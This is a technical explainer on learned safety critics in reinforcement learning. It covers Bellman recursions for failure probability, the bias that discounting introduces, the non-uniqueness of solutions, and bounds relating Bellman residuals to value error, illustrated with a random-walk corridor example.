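# Bellman consistency of learned safety critics that estimate failure probability

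## What does a safety critic estimate, and what is Bellman consistency?

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely an agent is to fail, given its situation and sometimes the action it is about to take. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, train safety critics for robots, vehicles and simulated bodies, and use them to block dangerous actions. Bellman consistency, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is agreement between the critic's estimate for one situation and its estimates for the situations that can come next. Suppose a robot is about to move into one of two positions, each equally likely, and the critic estimates the risk of a fall at 20% in one and 40% in the other. Its estimate for the present position should be 30%. If it is 5%, at least one of the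 three numbers is wrong, and an observer can see this without waiting for the robot to fall. It is harder to know how much can be inferred from such a mismatch about the true chance of failure, and which errors produce no mismatch.

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. A state $s$ describes everything that matters for what happens next, such as a car's position, heading and speed. An action $a$ is what the agent does in one step. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition is one step, in which the environment draws the next state $s'$ with a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that depends only on the current state and action. The failure set $F$ contains the states that count as failure, such as a robot on the floor or a car off the road. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1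 reduces the weight of an event for each step before it occurs.

### The recursion for failure probability

The failure probability $p^\pi(s)$ is the chance that the agent ever enters $F$ if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. It depends on both the state and the policy, so the same icy bend has a different failure probability for a cautious driver than for a reckless one.

Three cases cover every state. In a failure state the probability is 1. After a safe exit, meaning a state in which the episode ends without failure, it is 0. In any other state the agent has to take at least one more step, so the chance of failure splits according to where that step leads. Because the future depends only on the state the agent reaches, the chance of failure from there on is simply the failure probability of that next state:

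$$p^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p^\pi(s').$$

A state's failure probability is the average of its successors' failure probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) proved the same recursion in a more compact form, as the larger of this average and an indicator that is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. This form works because the average is always between 0 and 1, so the larger value is 1 in a failure state and the average in any other state.

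For example, suppose a walker in a corridor with positions 0 to 100 moves one place left or right with equal chance at every step. Position 0 is failure and position 100 is a safe exit, so their values are 1 and 0. Under the recursion, the value at each position in between is the average of its two neighbours' values, so all the values lie on a straight line and the failure probability at position $k$ is $1 - k/100$. At position 30 it is 0.70, which is the average of 0.71 at position 29 and 0.69 at position 31.

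Failure probabilities in this example differ between positions only because the walker can exit safely at 100. If position 100 were a wall that sent the walker back, the walker would eventually reach 0 from everywhere, and every failure probability would be 1. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, describe the same problem for robots in general. Over an infinite horizon, the probability of staying safe is typically zero everywhere unless some policy can make failure almost impossible, so it can't be used to distinguish good states from bad ones. One solution is to count only failures within a fixed number of steps. The recursion then also depends on the time remaining, and the probability of surviving $t+1$ steps is the average, over the next state, of the probability of surviving $t$ steps from there. *RECREG* (2026) takes this approach and trains its critic on the probability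 of failure within a finite horizon. Jang and colleagues instead learn how fast the survival probability decays in the long run, together with a score that ranks states relative to one another.

### Three quantities under one name

Researchers have used "safety critic", or a similar name, for three different quantities. The simplest is the probability of failure. Often the critic also takes an action as input and estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

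The second quantity is the discounted failure value, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used to train a critic for simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand. With $I(s)$ equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, it obeys

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the next state and the action that the policy takes there. The only change from the recursion above is the factor $\gamma$. Since an episode ends at the first failure, unrolling the equation leaves a single term for each possible future, and the value is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, with $N$ the number of steps until failure and $\gamma^N$ equal to 0 when failure never comes.

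Srinivasan and colleagues describe this target as the "true probability" that the policy will fail, though discounting makes it smaller than that whenever failure lies in the future. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), who trained their critic with the same recursion in *Recovery RL*, state that the value equals the probability of a future violation when the discount factor is 1. With a smaller factor, the value is the probability of failing if every step also had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending the episode harmlessly, which few users of a critic have in mind.

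For deterministic systems, in which each state has exactly one successor under a given policy, the discounted failure value is called the constraint decay function. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as $\gamma^{N(s)}$. The failure probability in a deterministic system can only be 0 or 1, but the constraint decay function can take values in between, so it should not be read as a probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.5 means that the system will certainly fail, about 69 steps from now. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) accordingly interprets the function's value as urgency. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the constraint decay function for deterministic systems and the safety critic, as an estimate of the probability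 of violation, for stochastic ones. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues needs only the set of states where the function is zero, since those are the states from which the policy never fails, so the scale of the other values hardly matters.

The safety margin value comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that determines the states from which a system can avoid failure. The designer supplies a signed distance $h(s)$ to the failure set, for example in metres, which is positive inside the set and negative outside it. The safety margin value under a policy is the largest, and therefore worst, $h$ along the future trajectory. A robot whose closest future approach to a wall is two metres has the value −2. The largest $h$ from now on is either the current $h$ or the largest from the next state $s'$ on, so the margin also satisfies a recursion, $V^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),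 V^\pi(s')\}$.

This equation is awkward for learning, because repeated updates need not settle on a single solution. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced a discounted version, which for a fixed policy reads

$$V^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V^\pi(s')\}.$$

Each application of this update multiplies the gap between any two candidate solutions by at most $\gamma$, so exactly one solution exists and learning can converge to it. The solution approaches the undiscounted margin as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the two can differ when $\gamma$ is less than 1. This is one reason *FAITH* (2026), which fits a critic of this type, presents the learned safe region as a practical estimate and claims no formal certificate for it.

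The sign of an accurate margin value classifies a state as safe or unsafe. Its magnitude is a distance, so measuring $h$ in centimetres instead of metres would multiply every value by 100 without changing the chance of a crash. Averaging margins over random outcomes can also hide the risk of failure. Suppose that 99 out of 100 futures keep the robot two metres clear of the wall and the remaining one ends a metre inside the failure set. The average of the worst distances is −1.97, which looks safe, but the failure probability is 1%. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) note in their survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, that the margin equation stops being useful for hard constraints once the policy or the environment is random. They also show that replacing the distance $h$ with the 0-or-1 failure indicator turns the equation of Fisac and colleagues into the recursion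 for the discounted failure value.

Of the three, only the undiscounted failure probability matches the ordinary meaning of "a 10% risk". The discounted failure value is a lower bound on that probability. The margin value is on a different scale, and Jang and colleagues fault critics of that type as surrogates that have not been calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe.

Sign conventions also differ between papers. A high number means danger in the critics of Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues. It means safety in Jang and colleagues and in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* by Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose critic is a discounted sum of specially designed rewards. The sign of margin values varies too. Positive means unsafe in the survey by Ganai and colleagues and in *FAITH*. Negative means failure in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate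 Functions* by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) and in *CrossSafe* (2026), which uses the name "HJ safety critic". These two papers therefore swap the minimum and maximum in the recursion. An overestimate can overstate the risk in one paper and understate it in another. From here on, a higher estimate means a higher risk.

### Use as an action filter

Most critics serve as filters. The agent's task policy proposes an action, the critic estimates its risk, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every blocked action to zero and let the policy choose among the rest. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead hand control to a separate recovery policy trained to reduce the estimated risk. Outside robotics, *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a similar monitor for agents built on language models. It intervenes when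 the probability of staying safe falls below a user-set limit, but it obtains that probability from a Markov chain over abstract states rather than from a critic trained on the recursion.

Suppose the walker in the corridor can choose its next step before going back to moving at random, and the filter has a threshold of 25%. With a correct critic, the filter at position 75 allows a step right, which leads to a failure probability of 24%, and blocks a step left, which leads to 26%. If the critic underestimates the risk at position 74 by two percentage points, the filter allows the step left. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the critic, and argue that their mechanism shields the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk.

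Good results with a filter do not prove that its critic is correct in this sense. In simulation, *Recovery RL* traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best earlier method, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. A critic can contribute to such a result by ranking actions correctly if someone has tuned the threshold to suit it. Sue and colleagues recommend such tuning. In theory the right threshold for their critic is zero, but a learned critic is never exact, so they raise the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. The estimates themselves must be accurate when an engineer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 and expects at most one failure in a hundred.

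A filter also changes the policy, which changes the failure probability that the critic should estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that a critic trained on all of the agent's past data could be too pessimistic, because a careful action early in an episode might be followed by reckless ones from an older, random policy. They therefore trained the critic on new runs of the filtered policy. Data gathered by the policy being evaluated are called on-policy, and data gathered by any other policy are called off-policy.

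### Residual, TD error, value error and calibration

Let $\hat p(s)$ be the critic's estimate of the failure probability. The Bellman residual is the estimate minus the target that the recursion computes from the successors:

$$\delta(s) = \hat p(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat p(s')\right]$$

in any state where the episode continues. In a failure state the target is 1 and after a safe exit it is 0. A critic is Bellman consistent if the residual is zero in every state. For a discounted critic the target carries the factor $\gamma$ as well. A negative residual means that a state looks safer than its successors imply.

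The value error is the estimate minus the true value, $\hat p(s) - p^\pi(s)$. This is the error that matters to anyone relying on the critic, but outside toy problems nobody can compute it exactly, because that requires the true value, which the critic is trained to estimate.

Suppose a critic in the corridor is right everywhere except at position 30, where it estimates 0.50 instead of 0.70. The value error there is −0.20. The successors' estimates still average 0.70, so the residual is also −0.20 and the check detects the mistake. But the residual is also nonzero at the neighboring positions, where the estimates are correct. At position 29 the estimate is 0.71, but the successors' estimates now average 0.61, so the residual is +0.10. The same happens at position 31. A nonzero residual shows that a state's estimate disagrees with its successors' estimates, but not which estimate is wrong.

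The TD (temporal-difference) error is the same difference, but computed from one observed transition instead of averaged over all possible transitions. Many authors reverse the sign and write it as target minus estimate. If the walker at position 30 steps right, a perfect critic has a TD error of 0.70 − 0.69 = +0.01, and if the walker steps left, the error is −0.01. Neither error is a fault in the critic, because the residual is the average of the TD errors over many steps from the same state, which here is zero.

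A critic is calibrated if about 10% of the states to which it assigns a 10% risk lead to failure, and likewise for every other risk it assigns. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy in each state. If walkers start equally often at each position from 1 to 99 in the corridor, half of them fail, so a critic that assigns 50% to every position is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong by 49 percentage points at position 1. Calibration also depends on which states the test includes. The same critic would be badly calibrated if walkers started only in the left half of the corridor.

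Measuring calibration or value error requires observed outcomes, which take a long time to collect. From position 30, the walker takes 2,100 steps on average to reach either end. Estimating the failure probability there with a standard error of two percentage points requires about 525 complete walks, or about 1.1 million steps. About 370 of those walks end in failure, and on a real robot each failure would be a fall or a collision. Even then, the labels may be imperfect. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the value error of margin-type critics for humanoid robots. They had to assume that a robot still safe at the end of a recorded episode would stay safe for good, and they warn that the labels can be biased where this does not hold.

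Computing the residual at position 30 requires three numbers from the critic and the knowledge that the coin is fair. An engineer doesn't have to wait for the walk to end or see a walker fail. Without a model of the transitions, the engineer can estimate the residual from recorded steps, including steps from episodes that were cut off early. The residual is attractive as a diagnostic because it is available this early and for individual states, so it might show where the critic is wrong.

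The residual is also close to the quantity that training already reduces. Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues both fit their critics by minimising the squared difference between the estimate for a state and a target built from the estimate for its successor. This is called bootstrapping, because the critic learns from its own predictions. The successor's estimate usually comes from a delayed copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. In its simplest form, the update moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the target. With a fraction of one tenth, the faulty 0.50 at position 30 would rise to 0.52 on average after one update, and the residual there would shrink from −0.20 to −0.18. A low residual at the end of training is therefore partly a sign that the optimisation worked. The critic reached it mostly by comparing its estimates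 with one another, and used the true outcome only at the steps where an episode ended.

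## Does perfect consistency mean the failure probability is right?

If a critic's Bellman residual is exactly zero in every state, its estimates solve the same recursion as the true failure probability. The estimates must therefore be correct if the recursion has only one solution. If it has several, the critic can be wrong in almost every state, and checking more residuals will not reveal the error.

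The corridor has only one solution, because failure at position 0 and the safe exit at position 100 fix both ends of the straight line. If the engineer forgets to mark position 100 as a safe exit and treats it as an ordinary position where the walker stays forever, the recursion there reduces to $\hat p(100) = \hat p(100)$, which any value satisfies. A critic that outputs 0.5 at position 100 can then have zero residuals at every position with a line that runs from 1 down to 0.5, which makes its estimate at position 30 0.85 instead of 0.70. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere also has zero residuals.

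The same problem arises with a parked car, a robot that has sat down, or any other safe state that returns to itself. Training does not correct the estimate for such a state, because the target is the critic's own estimate. The network's initial weights and its fit to other states determine the estimate, and any error spreads to other states. Suppose a walking robot has a 10% chance of falling at the next step and a 90% chance of sitting down safely. If the critic outputs 0.4 for the seated robot, the only consistent estimate for the walking robot is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

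### When there is only one solution

The usual way to prove that a Bellman equation has a single solution is to show that its operator is a contraction. The Bellman operator takes a critic and returns the target for every state. A consistent critic is a fixed point of the operator, which means the operator leaves it unchanged. The operator is a contraction if applying it to any two critics multiplies the largest gap between them by at most some fixed factor below 1. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because applying it would leave the gap between them unchanged instead of shrinking it. Applying a contraction repeatedly also leads to the fixed point from any starting critic, which is why designers of learning algorithms value the property.

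Without discounting, the operator for the failure probability is generally not a contraction. It averages the successors' estimates, which cannot widen the largest gap between two critics but may not narrow it. For example, if one critic's estimates in the corridor are 0.1 higher than another's at every position from 1 to 99, its targets are still 0.1 higher at positions 2 to 98. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) note the same difficulty for the probability of staying safe forever when the agent does not know in advance which of several tasks it faces.

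The corridor has a unique solution all the same, so a contraction is sufficient but not necessary. What matters is whether every episode ends. Take two consistent critics $f$ and $g$ with values between 0 and 1, both equal to 1 in failure states and 0 after a safe exit. Their difference is 0 wherever an episode ends, and in every other state it is the average of the differences at the successors. Following this recursion for $n$ steps gives

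$$|f(s) - g(s)| \le \Pr(\text{the episode is still running after } n \text{ steps} \mid s).$$

If every episode ends with probability 1, the right-hand side falls to zero as $n$ grows, so $f$ and $g$ are the same critic. Otherwise, let $q(s)$ be the probability that the episode runs forever from $s$. Since $q(s)$ is also the average of its values at the successor states, adding $c\,q(s)$ to the true failure probability, for any $c$ between 0 and 1, produces another consistent critic. With $c = 1$, the critic counts every endless safe episode as a failure. In a task with no safe exit, it outputs 1 everywhere.

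These false solutions can only overestimate the failure probability. If we unroll the recursion of any consistent critic for $n$ steps, its estimate equals the probability of failing within $n$ steps plus a contribution from the episodes still running, which cannot be negative. The estimate is therefore at least the probability of failing within $n$ steps, for every $n$, and so at least the failure probability. This argument requires residuals of exactly zero and a value of 1 in every failure state. It guarantees nothing if the training data contain no failures, because a critic that outputs 0 everywhere then fits the data perfectly. A critic that can only overestimate the risk may still be useless as a filter if it blocks every action.

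An engineer can remove the ambiguity without discounting by setting the value to 0 in states known to be safe forever, provided that every episode eventually reaches one of them or a failure. A fixed horizon, as in *RECREG*, also removes it. The probability of failing within zero steps is known in every state, the probability of failing within one step follows from it, and so on up to the horizon, so every value is determined.

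### The binary Bellman equation

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, worked out what the false solutions look like when a critic can output only 0 or 1. Their environment is deterministic, and the agent chooses among a finite number of actions. The correct value $b^\star(s,a)$ is 0 if the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still avoid failure forever by choosing well afterwards. It is 1 if failure is unavoidable. With $I(s)$ again equal to 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, and $s'$ the state that follows, it satisfies

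$$b(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s)) \min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

So an action is unsafe if the agent has already failed, or if the action leads to a state where every further action is unsafe. The equation takes a minimum because it assumes the best possible future choices, whereas the earlier recursion gives the failure probability of one given policy.

The operator is not a contraction, and the equation can have infinitely many solutions. One of them is the critic that outputs 1 everywhere, which Castellano and colleagues call spurious. For any other solution, let $C$ be the set of states in which at least one action has value 0. They proved that an agent starting in $C$ stays there forever, and never fails, as long as it avoids actions with value 1. They also proved that no sequence of actions leads into $C$ from outside.

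For example, suppose a robot is in one of two harmless, closed rooms. One solution marks both rooms as safe. Another marks only the left room as safe and gives every action in the right room the value 1, which is just as consistent because nothing connects the rooms. If a one-way door led from the right room to the left, the second solution would no longer be consistent, because going through the door would be a safe action in a room marked as unsafe. Consistent solutions can therefore differ in how much of the truly safe region they recognise, but none includes a doomed state in its safe set.

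To keep training away from the spurious solution, Castellano and colleagues give the critic safe data, which are state-action pairs the designer already knows to be safe. These might come from near a stable resting position or from runs of a trusted controller. The critic is a classifier that counts an output of at least one half as unsafe. The algorithm first computes the right-hand side of the equation for every recorded transition and labels the transition unsafe if the result is at least one half. It then trains the network until the network classifies all of these transitions and all of the safe data correctly. Training changes the network's outputs, so the algorithm recomputes the labels and repeats both steps until the network's classifications match the labels computed from its own outputs.

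One correctly labelled safe example rules out the solution that is 1 everywhere, but it doesn't select the largest safe region. Safe data from the left room would leave the status of the right room open. The final check is also one-sided, because transitions with a right-hand side below one half never enter the training set. It detects an action that the network classifies as safe but that leads to a state the network classifies as doomed. It can miss an action that the network wrongly classifies as unsafe.

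Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that fails when it falls past the horizontal, using a small grid of safe data near the upright position. They compared it with the discounted margin critic of Fisac and colleagues, trained with $\gamma = 0.9999$. The binary critic led to fewer failures during training, and its final policy was almost perfectly safe even though it chose at random among the actions the critic allowed. The discounted critic reached full safety only with its strictest thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions. These results are encouraging, but the pendulum's state has only two dimensions, angle and speed, and a designer can easily identify safe states.

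The method also does not estimate how likely failure is. In a deterministic environment, if the agent takes the best future actions, failure is either avoided or certain, so the value only needs to be 0 or 1. For a random policy, Castellano and colleagues define the value as 1 whenever failure has any positive probability, so a 1% risk and a 90% risk get the same value.

### What discounting fixes and what it changes

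Most designers instead use a discount factor $\gamma$. This makes the operator for the discounted failure value a contraction, as it does for the discounted safety margin, so there is exactly one solution. The seated robot's equation becomes $\hat p = \gamma \hat p$, which only $\hat p = 0$ satisfies.

The single solution is what the failure probability would be if every step had a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending the episode harmlessly. Li and colleagues proved the matching result for their discounted safety value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the episode would end harmlessly after 99 steps on average, so the solution leaves out most failures that lie much further ahead.

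The table below shows the discounted failure value for two cases of certain failure and the exact value for the walker at position 30 in the corridor. If failure is certain and $N$ steps away, the value is $\gamma^N$.

| Situation | Failure probability | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure after 100 steps | 1 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Certain failure after 500 steps | 1 | 0.007 | 0.606 | 0.951 |
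| Corridor, position 30 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

A critic that outputs these values has zero residual in every state because the values solve its own Bellman equation exactly. They are wrong only when someone reads them as failure probabilities.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a filter that blocks an action when the estimate exceeds 10% will allow one that leads to certain failure if the failure is 230 or more steps away. For example, a drone flying out over the sea may go too far for its battery to bring it back. If it will come down in 500 steps, the estimate is 0.007 and the filter does not intervene. The estimate exceeds 10% only when 229 steps remain, and by then no action can save the drone. Late intervention does less harm if failure is certain only under the current policy and a recovery policy could still prevent it.

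In the corridor, the same filter with the same discount factor allows every position from 17 upwards, although a walker at position 17 has an 83% chance of failing. If the filter used the true failure probability, it would allow only positions from 90 upwards.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, because very different risks can have the same score. A state with certain failure in 100 steps scores 0.366, and so does a state with a 37% chance of failure at the next step and no risk after that. A threshold low enough to block certain failure in 500 steps would also block an action with a one-off risk of 0.7%. Castellano and colleagues make the related objection that, for discounted critics, no straightforward rule connects the discount factor to the threshold needed for a safe policy.

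Raising $\gamma$ reduces the bias but weakens the contraction. Guaranteeing that the error shrinks to a hundredth of its initial size takes 459 applications of the operator with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 46,000 with $\gamma = 0.9999$. At the higher $\gamma$, a residual of a given size can also correspond to a larger error. The estimate at position 30 in the corridor is still 0.60 instead of 0.70, because walks from there are so long.

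Discounting can even reverse the sign of a safety margin value. Suppose a robot is one metre outside the failure set, so that $h = -1$, for $N$ steps, and then ends up one metre inside it, where $h = 1$, and stays there. The undiscounted margin is 1 from the start, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. Solving the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues for this case gives

$$V = -1 + 2\gamma^N.$$

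With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative when failure is 69 or more steps away, so the critic classifies a doomed state as safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) still uses this equation to estimate the safety of a policy that also pursues a task. Its safe set, determined by the sign of the value, is exact only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

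### Operators that keep the sign or the support

Several methods from 2026 aim to keep the unique solution of a discounted equation without losing the boundary between safe and unsafe states. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the distance itself. For a fixed policy in discrete time, and with $h$ positive inside the failure set, their approach gives

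$$V(s) = \max\{h(s),\, \gamma V(s')\},$$

so the value is the largest $\gamma^t h(s_t)$ along the future trajectory. Multiplying a distance by a positive number never changes its sign, and the value is therefore positive exactly when the trajectory enters the failure set. In the example above it is $\gamma^N$, which is positive however far away the failure is. The operator is a contraction, so this is also the only solution.

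The correct sign is hard to use if failures can be far in the future. For a robot that never fails, discounting shrinks every negative distance towards 0 over time, so the largest discounted value over an infinite future is exactly 0. A robot that will certainly fail in 500 steps has a value of 0.007 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The exact solution separates the two robots, but a neural network with a typical error of 0.01 would not.

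El-Hajj and colleagues compared their learned values for a simulated car with an undiscounted numerical solution. The values differed in size, as expected, but the boundaries of the unsafe region were well aligned. The car drove at one metre per second, could turn at up to one radian per second, and had to avoid an obstacle with a radius of half a metre. A car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about a second, so the test included no failures far in the future. The proof of convergence also covers only exact updates. They leave open whether it extends to a neural network, because fitting the network after each update could undo the contraction.

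λ-reachability, the method that Chen and colleagues developed for humanoid robots, uses more of the recorded trajectory. Each training target takes the largest $h$ over a random number $n$ of recorded steps, which averages $1/(1-\lambda)$. With probability $\delta^n$, the target also includes the critic's own estimate for the state at the end of those steps. Otherwise it ignores everything after them. The operator is a contraction whenever $\delta$ is below 1, and its solution approaches the undiscounted margin as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The designer can therefore reduce the bias through $\lambda$ and keep the contraction through $\delta$, while in the equation of Fisac and colleagues $\gamma$ controls both.

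For any $\lambda$ below 1, the solution is at most the true margin, so its errors make states look safer than they are. Chen and colleagues set both parameters to 0.99. With these settings, the solution to their equation for the robot that moves from one metre outside the failure set to one metre inside has the wrong sign when failure is 167 or more steps away. This improves on 69 steps but does not remove the bias.

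In simulation on flat ground, the discounted one-step baseline classified as safe 49.31% of the states that later led to a violation, compared with 0.21% for λ-reachability. On a real robot that had to avoid thrown balls, the rates were 72.20% for the baseline and 30.54% for λ-reachability. Chen and colleagues attribute the baseline's failures to slow learning, since information about a fall moves back only one step per update. Discount bias could also contribute, and their experiments do not separate the two causes. Their variant with $\lambda = 0$ misclassified 47.42% of these states on flat ground, but its average target is the discounted one-step target with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$, so it has both the same bias and the same slow learning.

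*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) discounts safe arrival instead of failure. The designer first certifies a small region in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. In a deterministic system with discount factor $\beta$, the discounted safe-arrival value is $\beta^N$ if the policy reaches this region after $N$ steps without failing first, and 0 if it never does. A high safe-arrival value therefore means safety. The equation again has a unique solution, which is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted version.

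With this choice, discounting errs on the side of caution. A state from which the system is certain to arrive safely after 500 steps scores only 0.007 with $\beta = 0.99$, so a filter with a fixed threshold would reject this safe state. Yun and colleagues use the score to train a backup policy to reach the certified region quickly, not to estimate risk. A separate layer then simulates this policy with a known model of the system and restricts the agent's actions so that a safe return remains possible. The agent stayed safe in all of their test episodes with a simulated ground vehicle and quadrotor. This result supports the whole system, including the model and the certified region, but is not evidence that the critic's values are accurate.

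In a deterministic system, a correct sign or support is enough to tell whether the failure probability is 0 or 1. The size of the value still isn't a probability, since a doomed state and a safe one both scored 0.007. In a random environment, even perfect knowledge of the support may be useless for estimating risk. The walker in the corridor can either fail or exit safely from every position between 1 and 99. A critic that was correct only about which outcomes are possible would treat positions 1 and 99 alike, although the failure probability is 99% at one and 1% at the other.

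## How large an error can a small residual hide?

A unique solution guarantees correct estimates only if every residual is exactly zero, which a trained neural network never achieves. An engineer who sees small residuals therefore can't assume the estimates are even roughly right. In the corridor, a critic can have a residual of 0.01 percentage points at every position and still estimate a 1% risk where the true risk is 10%.

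### Why errors cancel

Let $e(s)$ be the value error, so that each estimate is the true value plus $e(s)$. Substituting this into the residual of a critic with discount factor $\gamma$ gives, in any state where the episode continues,

$$\delta(s) = \left(p^\pi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[p^\pi(s')]\right) + \left(e(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s')]\right).$$

The first bracket is zero because the true values satisfy the recursion, which leaves

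$$\delta(s) = e(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s')].$$

The residual at a state is the value error there minus the average value error of its successors, discounted by $\gamma$. For the undiscounted failure probability, $\gamma$ is 1. In a failure state or after a safe exit, the target is the true value, so the residual equals the value error.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto et al., 2022) derives this identity for value functions in general and points out that errors of the same sign cancel. Suppose a critic in the corridor is 0.20 too low at positions 29, 30 and 31 and correct elsewhere. The residual at position 30 was −0.20 when that position alone was wrong, but it is now −0.20 + 0.20 = 0 because both neighbours have the same error. The only nonzero residuals are −0.10 at positions 29 and 31 and +0.10 at positions 28 and 32.

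Neural networks are prone to this kind of error because they tend to give similar outputs for similar states, and a single step usually changes the state only a little. The estimates for a state and its successors are therefore often wrong in the same direction.

Errors of opposite sign at neighboring positions add up in the residual instead. Suppose a zigzag critic is 0.01 too high at every odd position in the corridor and 0.01 too low at every even position from 2 to 98. Each step takes the walker between an odd and an even position, so the residual is 0.02 in size at almost every position, twice the value error. A critic with smooth errors can have much smaller residuals but much larger value errors. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in any Markov decision process, a less accurate value function can have a smaller expected residual in every state than a more accurate one. They also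 observed less accurate trained networks with smaller residuals.

### Recovering the error from the residuals

The identity also works in the other direction. Rearranged, it reads $e(s) = \delta(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s')]$, so the error in a state is its own residual plus the discounted error that it inherits from its successors. Their errors have the same form. If the critic has the correct values in failure states and after safe exits, repeated substitution gives

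$$e(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \delta(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the episode ends. The value error is the expected discounted sum of the residuals that the agent will pass through. Fujimoto and colleagues write the same result as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an average residual, with each future state weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits it.

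For a deterministic chain without discounting, the error at a state is the sum of the residuals from that state to the end. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) stress in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that this holds for any critic at any point in training. A small residual at each step therefore does not guarantee a small error at the start.

With $\gamma = 1$, the formula applies only if every episode ends with probability 1, so it does not cover the robot that can sit safely forever. The same condition rules out false solutions.

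Without discounting, each state contributes to the sum its residual multiplied by the expected number of visits to it before the episode ends. A large residual in a rarely visited state can therefore produce the same error as a tiny residual in every state.

### Bounds with and without discounting

An engineer who knows only the size of the residuals can still bound the error. Let $C$ be the largest absolute residual and $M$ the largest absolute value error. Each term in the discounted sum is at most $C\gamma^t$ in size, so the error cannot exceed $C(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = C/(1-\gamma)$. In the other direction, the identity implies that no residual can exceed $M + \gamma M$. Together these give

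$$\frac{C}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}.$$

Fujimoto and colleagues proved both bounds and showed that neither can be improved in general. An error that is the same in every state reaches the upper bound, and errors that alternate in sign between two states reach the lower one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest residual of 0.005, the largest error can be anywhere from about 0.0025 to 0.5.

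Fujimoto and colleagues state the same bounds for averages. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average absolute residual of 1 would allow an average absolute error between about 0.5 and 100. The upper bound, however, requires the weights in the average to be stationary, meaning that one more step under the policy leaves the distribution over states unchanged. Fujimoto and colleagues weight states by discounted visits from the start of an episode, and the upper bound can fail with those weights. Suppose an agent moves along a one-way track and the only nonzero residual is in the state it reaches after 200 steps. That residual causes an error in all 201 states up to that point, and the average error is 201 times the average residual. When every episode ends, the only stationary weights lie on the end states, so for a safety critic the bound on the largest error is the one to rely on.

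For an undiscounted failure probability, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite and the upper bound is useless. The sum of residuals suggests a replacement. If $N(s)$ is the expected number of steps from $s$ until the episode ends, then

$$|e(s)| \le N(s)\, \max_x |\delta(x)|.$$

In *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Hansen (2012) reviews a more general bound by Dimitri Bertsekas, which also covers problems where the agent chooses its actions to minimise cost. Hansen shows that the discounted bound is a special case, because an episode that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average.

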